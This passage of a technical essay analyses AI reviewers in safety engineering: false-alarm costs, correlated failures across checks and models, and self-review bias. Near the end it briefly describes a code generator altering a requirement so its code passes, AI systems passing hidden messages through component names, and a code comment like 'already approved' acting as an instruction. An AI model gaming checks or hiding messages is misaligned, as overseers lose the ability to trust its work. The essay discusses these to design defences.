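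Counting the engineers' time raises the break-even rate. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors under setting A total 48 × 100 + 196 = 4,996 units, and setting B does better only if engineers act on at least 87% of its correct reports. Giving misses more weight moves this figure closer to 80%, but never below it.

False alarms can weaken engineers' response to the tool's reports in several ways. Setting B produces about eight false alarms for each correct report, so an engineer who has just rejected eight may reject the next one after a glance. She may also put the reports off until just before the release, or the team may switch the tool off. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same problem, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect, in safety-related workplaces generally. Designers set alarm thresholds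 very low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false, and operators come to trust them less and respond more slowly or not at all.

### Experiments with false and missing alarms

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007) compared an alarm that often sounds for no reason with one that often stays silent when it should sound. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials.

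Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The other two groups had imperfect alarms that were wrong equally often. One sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that students accepted | 93% | 100% |
| Average time to respond to a correct alarm | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
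| Alarm errors that students went along with | 35% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (how well students told failures from normal readings) | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students without an alarm had a sensitivity of 3.03, so the frequent false alarms left students worse off than having no alarm. The alarm with misses did not reduce sensitivity by a statistically significant amount.

The students did not ignore the alarms, so this result is less damaging to Di Miscio and Saracino's preference than it first appears. They apparently checked the gauge before responding, which took longer, and they still accepted 93% of the correct alarms, well above both break-even rates for setting B. Engineers may accept a smaller share. The students' alarm was right 56% of the time, compared with 11% for setting B, and their trials lasted 40 minutes in total. The students also saw after every trial whether they had been right, whereas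 an engineer who dismisses a correct report may not find out for months.

The 35% is more worrying because if engineers accepted that share of setting B's 1,470 false alarms, they would change about 515 sound requirements. Most of those changes might be harmless rewording, but if one in 15 introduced a defect as serious as the ones the tool finds, setting B would lose its advantage over setting A.

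Dixon and colleagues also found that false alarms changed what students did when the alarm was silent. The students kept checking the gauge, even though this alarm never missed a failure, and controlled the ball less well as a result. The extra checking was unnecessary in the experiment but could be useful in a review, because an AI reviewer does miss defects and engineers are supposed to read the requirements anyway. A tool that people slightly distrust may therefore cause less automation bias than one they believe when it reports no defects.

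Research on driver warnings partly supports this idea but also casts doubt on the cry wolf effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a study in which false alarms had an advantage over perfect alarms, because people who ignored the unreliable system suffered less when it missed something. It also cites two simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. The effect therefore depends on the task, and these results are a poor guide to how engineers review because drivers have only seconds to react, while engineers have 15 minutes per report.

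### What developers tolerate in practice

Software developers have decades of experience with static analysis. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for suspicious patterns, part of everyday work. Google first put the findings on a dashboard in 2006, but few developers looked at it. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Google then showed the warnings during code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

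Engineers fixed at most 37% of the bugs they had filed, assuming every fix came from a filed bug report. This is closer to the response rate in the example than most field data, and it is far below 80%. But the code was already in use, and many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Engineers should respond more often to a missing emergency exemption in a braking requirement.

Google now allows at most 10% "effective false positives" among the warnings it shows in code review. These are warnings that lead to no useful action by the developer, including correct warnings that the developer did not understand. Developers can mark a warning "Not useful", and Google disables an analysis when they do this too often. One commercial vendor found that trouble starts above about 30%. Setting A, with 55% false alarms, and setting B, with 89%, would exceed both limits.

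Safety teams need not adopt Google's limit, because Google can replace faulty software on its own servers fairly cheaply, while a carmaker may have to recall cars. O'Callahan (2017) also observed in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* that some developers had begun to accept high false-alarm rates, at least in some fields, contrary to what he had learned as a student. But the limits do show what people tolerate when they are free to ignore a tool. Even if a mandatory checkpoint forces engineers to open every report, they may not think about it.

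Engineers' responses to a warning depend on its wording and where it appears, as well as its accuracy. One of Google's checks warned correctly about a function that accepts only one kind of placeholder in its text, but about once a week a developer reported the warning as wrong. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to say directly which placeholder the function accepts. At Facebook, developers fixed more than 70% of an analysis tool's findings once the findings appeared on each code change during review, according to TechBeacon.

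### How developers treat AI review comments

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,486 AI comments and 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects. Developers acted on 60% of the human comments, but on 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. They acted more often on comments about specific lines than on comments about a whole file. The tools mostly used models that are now old.

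*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It covers 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects, where people marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Better tools probably explain part of the difference, but the two studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues looked for a matching change in the code, while Cynthia and colleagues counted discussions marked as resolved.

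A developer can close a discussion without fixing anything. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities. The developer makes it reject negative numbers, so the reviewer's example now works, but the function still accepts zero. A later change can also bring back a properly fixed defect. Alenezi's measurements use artificial code histories, so they do not show how often this happens in real projects.

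These rates can't be compared directly with the 80% in the example, because they mix correct comments with false alarms. The developers responded perfectly if every comment they left open was wrong, but more than a quarter of the reported defects remained in the code if every one was right. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* explains that nobody knows the full set of real defects in industrial code, so companies instead count how often a report leads to a change.

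Cynthia and colleagues found some of the reasons comments stay unresolved by reading developers' replies. In a sample of 470 unresolved comments with replies, developers said in 112 cases that the code was intentional and in 67 that the AI was wrong. In 114 cases, they had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had replies. The other 93% have no recorded reason, so nobody can tell how many of them were false alarms and how many pointed to real defects.

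### NVIDIA's 2.6 million findings in Linux

Gurvitz, Singha and colleagues (2026) presented an extreme case at the London workshop in *Taming the Violation Tsunami*. They used Coverity, a commercial analysis program, to check version 6.17 of the Linux kernel against the MISRA coding rules. The program reported 2,648,405 violations in 2,354,139 lines of code, more than one per line. An engineer who spent one minute reading each violation would need about 5,500 working days.

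Most of the violations are harmless. Rule 17.7, for example, requires programmers to use every value that a function returns. Linux violates it 7,917 times in calls to a single logging function, because programmers rarely need to know whether the message was written. Some earlier projects avoided so many warnings by selecting only the rules with few violations. But a team that dropped rule 17.7 for this reason would have missed a real security vulnerability that Gurvitz and colleagues found with it. A function that copies data ignored a return value indicating that its preparation had failed, so the kernel could go on to use memory that had not been filled and expose its old contents.

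NVIDIA instead uses a language model to sort the violations into three categories. "Deviated" means the code contains proof that the violation cannot cause a failure. "Potential issue" means there is a sign of danger or no proof of safety, and "unknown" means the model could not classify the violation as either, usually because it lacked context. An optional stage grades the potential issues so that engineers can start with the most important ones. The AI then tries to write a test that makes the software fail. If it succeeds, the violation counts as a bug.

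The method is fast enough to be practical for at least some rules. For 584 violations of a rule about uninitialised variables, the model processed 1,749 queries in 31 minutes. At that pace, all 2.6 million violations would take about 98 days on the same small virtual machine, but grouping violations can shorten this a great deal. With such optimisations, NVIDIA handled 12,010 violations of another rule in 35 seconds with three queries, although it postponed writing the records that justify each deviation.

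Gurvitz and colleagues conclude that the method works, citing the vulnerability they found. This shows that the AI can find a rare vulnerability, but not how many others it sorted into "deviated". They give no error rate for the sorting.

### How a filter can bring the misses back

A company could put a similar filter behind an AI reviewer for requirements. If the filter removed 90% of setting B's false alarms and kept 90% of its correct reports, engineers would receive 171 correct reports and 147 false alarms. If they acted on 95% of the correct reports, they would fix about 162 defects, ten more than under setting A, with fewer false alarms.

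But the filter has also discarded 19 correct reports, so the two tools together miss 29 defects instead of 10. The company chose setting B for its 95% recall, but the combined recall is 85.5%. If the filter keeps less than 84% of the correct reports, engineers receive fewer correct reports than they would under setting A.

The filter is also most likely to discard the extra defects that setting B was chosen to find. Setting A finds 160 defects, presumably the clearer ones, and setting B's lower threshold adds 30 that the reviewer is less certain about. A filter might keep 95% of the clear ones and only a quarter of the others. That leaves 152 + 7.5, or about 160 correct reports, which is what setting A finds without an extra tool to maintain. To do better, the filter needs information that the reviewer lacked, such as the hazard analysis behind the requirement.

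NVIDIA's categories reduce this danger by treating a violation as a potential issue unless there is proof that it is harmless. However, the AI itself supplies that proof. People at NVIDIA review the deviation records, but they can't carefully review millions of them. An optional stage could also make an error permanent. If all violations of a rule are classed as "deviated" over several Linux versions, the team can downgrade the rule and justify ignoring it when resources are short. If the AI classed them that way because it misunderstood the rule, the team would stop checking them because of the AI's repeated mistake.

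### Ways to reduce the nuisance

The measures that Di Miscio and Saracino list against false alarms, such as voting, all change the reviewer that produces the reports. A company can also change how the remaining reports reach the engineers.

**Attaching evidence to each report** has the best support. The result from Google's reworded warning comes from a simple before-and-after comparison. Cynthia and colleagues found that a suggested code change was the strongest predictor that people would resolve a comment, and that people were less likely to resolve long comments. Sun and colleagues also found that short comments with code were more likely to lead to changes. These are correlations, and people may accept a ready-made fix because it is easy, even when it is wrong. For a requirement, it is safer to show the conflicting sentences side by side, such as "shall not exceed 8" next to the 5 in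 the hazard analysis. An engineer can check that in seconds without the AI proposing new wording.

Grouping duplicates at least saves effort. NVIDIA wrote one permit for the 7,917 harmless log calls, and an ordinary program applies it by matching text. The permit is safe because it covers only one function and one reason, though Gurvitz and colleagues note that this fails if a safety function depends on the message being written. A permit for all of rule 17.7 would have hidden the vulnerability. The researchers have not measured how often a permit covers a violation it shouldn't.

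Ranking by severity is part of NVIDIA's method, but Gurvitz and colleagues report no results for it. In the example, it mainly reduces false alarms for engineers who don't work on safety-related requirements. If the company uses setting B only for the 1,000 safety-related requirements, the engineers responsible for them, whose response matters most, still get 147 false alarms with 19 correct reports, the same ratio as before.

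**A cap on daily volume** also lacks a comparable test, and its effect depends on the order of the reports. Suppose the cap is 40 reports a day and the release is 20 days away. Engineers then read 800 of the 1,660 reports. In random order, these include about 92 correct reports, compared with 160 at setting A. If the tool puts the most likely defects first, the 800 include those 160 and about 10 more. A cap therefore needs a reliable ranking by probability, and the company has to count every unread report as a possible miss. Google's 10% limit applies to false alarms instead of volume, but switching off a noisy check also removes its correct warnings.

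**A sample audit of dismissed reports** can show whether the response has fallen below the break-even rate. If engineers act on 95% of setting B's correct reports and reject all the false alarms, about 10 of the 1,480 dismissed reports are correct. If they act on only 75%, about 48 of 1,518 are. A second team that carefully rechecks 150 dismissed reports would expect to find one correct report at the 95% rate and nearly five at the 75% rate. Because these counts are small, the company should combine the results from several releases. The auditors should reach their own verdict on each report before seeing why their colleagues dismissed it.

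The same audit is much weaker for NVIDIA's Linux findings. Suppose the AI sorts 2.6 million of them into "deviated", and engineers check 300 at random and find no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but that still allows 26,000 wrongly dismissed violations. To show that there are fewer than 100, they would have to check about 78,000 without finding any mistakes. Companies could share that work because the Linux code is public, and the ELISA Project plans to revive its Tools Working Group, initially to focus on classifying such findings. The audit would be more efficient if engineers checked the dangerous rules and the safety-related parts of the kernel more heavily, and planted known bugs among the violations to see how many the AI dismisses.

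## Whether the layers fail independently

If an engineer dismisses a correct defect report along with the false alarms, a later check may still find the defect. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of defects, engineers miss 30% and tests miss 10%. If these checks fail independently, a defect that escapes one of them is no more likely than any other to escape the next. The share that escapes all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6%.

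The result is much worse if the checks have a shared blind spot, meaning a kind of defect that several layers miss for the same reason. If 5% of defects are invisible to every check and the three miss rates hold for the rest, the share that passes is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557, or about 5.6%. That is roughly nine times as many, and most of them come from the blind spot. Better checks of the same kind then achieve little:

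| Change | Defects that pass every check |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 20% of the visible defects | 5.1% |
| Halve the miss rates of all three checks | 5.1% |
| Halve the shared blind spot | 3.1% |

### Swiss cheese and layers of protection

The best-known model of layered safety comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Critics object that the model doesn't explain what the holes are or why they line up, which makes it more useful for describing an accident afterwards than for preventing one.

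Nancy Leveson's accident model, the basis of the hazard analysis STPA, departs further from the Swiss cheese model. As Tetteh and colleagues summarise it, most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions among components that each work as designed. This fits AI review well, because an AI reviewer can perform exactly as specified and still weaken the next layer if its clean reports make engineers read less carefully.

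In layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, analysts estimate how often something could start an accident and multiply this by each safeguard's probability of failure. They count a safeguard as a layer only if it works regardless of what started the accident and whether the other safeguards have failed. If an alarm and an automatic valve on a tank both rely on one level sensor, a stuck sensor disables both, so analysts do not count them as two layers.

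Applied to AI, this rule would exclude a reviewer that uses the same model as the generator, because whatever caused the error could also cause the reviewer to miss it. It also would not count an AI reviewer and an engineer as two layers if the engineer reads the AI's verdict before reviewing the work.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Software engineers once hoped that these versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

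Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

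The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities had the shared faults, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

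Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original conclusion covered only one application. It ruled out the assumption that the reliability of N-version programming can be calculated as if the versions failed independently, but it did not rule out N-version programming itself.

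Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even if the people who wrote them have no habits in common. The same reasoning applies to defects. Suppose half of the defects are hard to find, and two checks each miss 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each check misses 20% overall, so if they failed independently, 4% of defects would escape both. The actual figure is (0.05² + 0.35²)/2 = 6.25%. If the second check instead missed 35% of the defects that are easy for the first and 5% of those that are hard for it, only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% would escape both, which is fewer than if the checks were independent.

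Testing for independence becomes impractical when the required reliability is very high. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.6% of defects pass three checks, a company would have to plant about 500 defects and have none get past all three. To show that no more than one in a million pass, it would need about 3 million.

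### One model as writer and reviewer

Having a model review its own work is the most obvious way to create a shared blind spot. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), language models modernised old code and then judged whether the new version still behaved the same. An independent check found that the behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 31.7% of these.

The models varied widely around this average. Five missed almost none of their own errors, while five missed between 20% and 100%. Models that made fewer errors did not reliably catch a larger share of them. One model changed the behaviour in 65% of its attempts and recognised every case, while another changed it in 42% and recognised none. A company therefore can't assume that a model that writes code well can also check it.

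*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar overall rate for security. A formal solver, which analyses code mathematically, had proved that 89 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. When asked to look for vulnerabilities, the models that had written the code recognised 70 of the 89 and missed 19 (21.3%). This rate means little without a false-alarm rate, but the models could evidently recognise many of the flaws they had introduced.

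Neither result shows that a different reviewer would have done better. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) comes closer, because it presents the same errors to a model either as part of its own answer or as someone else's. Most models corrected the errors more often when they were presented as someone else's. The gap was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where 0% would mean no difference. The models also corrected more of their own errors when they had to continue with a word such as "But", so at least part of the problem was that they did not start looking for errors. Submitting a draft in a new session, without saying who wrote it, might help for the same reason.

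Results for newer models vary. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts, but Claude Opus 4.7 had little to gain, probably because it had already done more checking while writing. Claude took 86 seconds per task, compared with 39 for Codex. The second pass could also break a correct program by tidying up a delicate boundary case, which is a good reason not to let reviewers edit the code.

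Models also tend to prefer their own output when they act as judges. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this preference is mostly justified, because models that write better answers also judge better. The preference does harm when the model's own answer is wrong, which is when a safety team needs a reviewer.

### Different models with the same mistakes

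Using another company's model avoids some of these problems, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

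Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing two old models with two better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that both make. Comparing this agreement with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone.

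In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more than expected and 1 is the maximum. To find models that work differently, they compressed pairs of answers to unrelated questions, because a compression program needs less space to store two texts together if they share patterns.

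The most similar pairs by this measure scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect (0.141 and 0.139). A company could use this method to choose a reviewer that differs from its generator, without access to either model's inner workings. But even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected, and the correlation is modest, so it guarantees nothing about any particular pair.

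In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents from several vendors, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and 27 of these programs never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

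Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. This overstates the benefit of voting, because one program with 10,469 failures raised the first average, which would otherwise have been about 173. The published counts also suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If at least two of the three programs come from that group, the majority is wrong on all 419. The main cause was that many agents drew the circle that passes through three points, although the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them.

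Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models, some of them now old, on 224 programming problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. They also calculated how much the vote would have gained if the programs had failed independently. The vote achieved 44% of that gain overall, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made little difference.

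Failures coincided even more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for safety, which often depends on exceptions like the one for emergency braking. However, single-model groups were correct more often in absolute terms (94%, compared with 91% for mixed groups), probably because more of the single-model groups came from strong models. Replacing a strong reviewer with a weak one from another vendor can therefore lose more in recall than it gains in independence.

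Both experiments concern programs, and a reviewer of requirements might share more or fewer errors with a generator. But the experiments do show that a second model coming from a different vendor is weak evidence that it is an independent layer.

### Errors that every layer inherits

Completely different checks can still rely on the same document. The code and the tests, for example, will both be wrong if they take the braking limit of 8 from a wrong requirement, even if unrelated models wrote them. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures in their experiment to an ambiguity in the specification, which more diverse models could not have resolved.

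Tests derived from the code have a similar problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites research by Konstantinou and colleagues (2024), who found that the expected results in AI-generated tests tend to reflect what a program does instead of what its authors intended.

The reference answers used to measure errors can be wrong too. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, in at least one case because the question was flawed. When several different reviewers object to a requirement that the experts consider correct, the team should recheck the requirement before counting their objections as false alarms.

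Engineers are also more likely to miss a defect the AI missed if they read its verdict first. In the earlier example with planted defects, engineers missed 15% on their own and 57.5% after a clean AI report. If the AI misses 30% of defects, 4.5% get past both the AI and the engineers if the engineers work alone (0.3 × 0.15), and about 17% do if they see the report first (0.3 × 0.575). A company that measured the two miss rates separately and multiplied them would get 4.5%, even if its engineers always read the report first.

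### Separating the layers

Göpfert and colleagues observe that changing the objectives, the constraints or the validation method can make an invalid design look valid. They conclude that setting the task, carrying it out and validating the result must be separate, so a design system must not cross-check its own designs or alter its task. Otherwise, a code generator that fails the test for a limit of 5 could change the requirement to 8 and pass.

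Companies can enforce much of this with ordinary access rights, which cost little. The generator may read the requirements and tests but not edit them. Göpfert and colleagues also want to stop a design system from passing hidden messages to other models, for example through the name of a component. A reviewer should therefore not treat a code comment such as "already approved" as an instruction. But tighter limits on information make it harder to improve a design over several rounds, and Göpfert and colleagues call their considerations theoretical.

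Access rights don't give the reviewer different weaknesses from the generator. That takes a different kind of check, and each has its own cost:

| Separate check | What it can still share with other layers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and formal proofs | Errors in the rule or property that someone wrote down | Specialists' time to state the rules precisely |
| A different language model | Training data and input documents | A second set of false alarms |
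| Engineers who work from the source document | Errors in that document and common human misunderstandings | The hours for a full review |
| Tests on hardware | Scenarios and limits that people chose badly | Test equipment, and finding defects late |

Fixed rules come closest to having the opposite weaknesses of a language model. Tetteh and colleagues' hazard analysis tool uses ordinary code to create an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of failure, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also lists the controllers, and the code creates no slots for any it leaves out. Formal solvers have a similar limit. They can prove that code never brakes harder than a specified value without an emergency, but they do not check whether that value should be 5 or 8. The evidence for solvers is good when someone can state the defect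 precisely, since the solver in *Broken by Default* proved the existence of flaws that the models had written and partly overlooked.

A different language model is easy to add as a second reviewer, and running it costs little compared with an engineer's time. Suppose two reviewers at setting A each find 80% of the 200 defects in 10,000 requirements, and 10% of the defects are invisible to both. If they otherwise fail independently, together they find about 178 defects and raise about 388 false alarms, compared with 160 defects and 196 false alarms for one reviewer. That is about 11 additional false alarms for each additional defect found, compared with 42 when the threshold is lowered to setting B. A second model could therefore raise recall with fewer additional false alarms, though in this example the two reviewers can never find more than 90% of the defects. Nogueira and colleagues' results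 support a partial benefit from mixing models, and repeated runs of one reviewer give a smaller benefit.

Engineers who start from the hazard analysis can find a wrong limit that every later document repeats. The National Academies recommend that the team that verifies a product be separate from the teams that write its requirements and implement them. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently and treat good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. These recommendations concern machine learning inside products, but they apply equally well to AI used to develop them. Knight and Leveson found that people who never spoke to each other still made the same mistakes, which is a reason to give agreement less weight than disagreement. There is little direct evidence that engineers catch more AI errors when they work from the source document.

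Hardware tests can reveal a wrong limit in the requirement if the team compares the measured braking with the safety goal. But the team can only test situations it has thought of, so if nobody considered emergency braking on a slope, the tests won't include it. Göpfert and colleagues recommend combining tests with an understanding of the design because each is incomplete.

### When later layers can catch a miss

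Di Miscio and Saracino's preference for false alarms makes sense only if a company can't rely on later layers to catch what the AI reviewer misses. That depends on the defect. A test written from the requirement will almost certainly find an 8 that a programmer mistyped in the code, but not one that was already in the requirement. A hazard rated too low is even worse, because the rating determines how much checking the team does afterwards.

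Whether the later checks fail independently changes how many false alarms are worth accepting. Setting B finds 30 more defects than setting A and raises 1,274 more false alarms. If the two later checks fail independently and miss 30% and 10% of defects, only 3% of those 30, or about one, would have reached the product under setting A. Keeping that defect out then means reviewing about 1,400 false alarms per defect, which takes 350 hours at 15 minutes each. If both later checks would miss all 30, it means reviewing 42 false alarms per defect, which takes less than 11 hours. The premise therefore holds for errors in hazard ratings and safety requirements, and for omissions that later documents copy. It is much weaker for coding errors that independent tests can expose.

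A company can measure how much its layers' failures overlap by putting the same planted defects through two checks. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 40 of 200 defects and engineers, working in their usual way, miss 60. If the two checks fail independently, about 12 defects should get past both. If 30 do, the engineers caught only 10 of the 40 defects that the AI reviewer missed, so their miss rate on those defects is 75%, compared with 30% overall.
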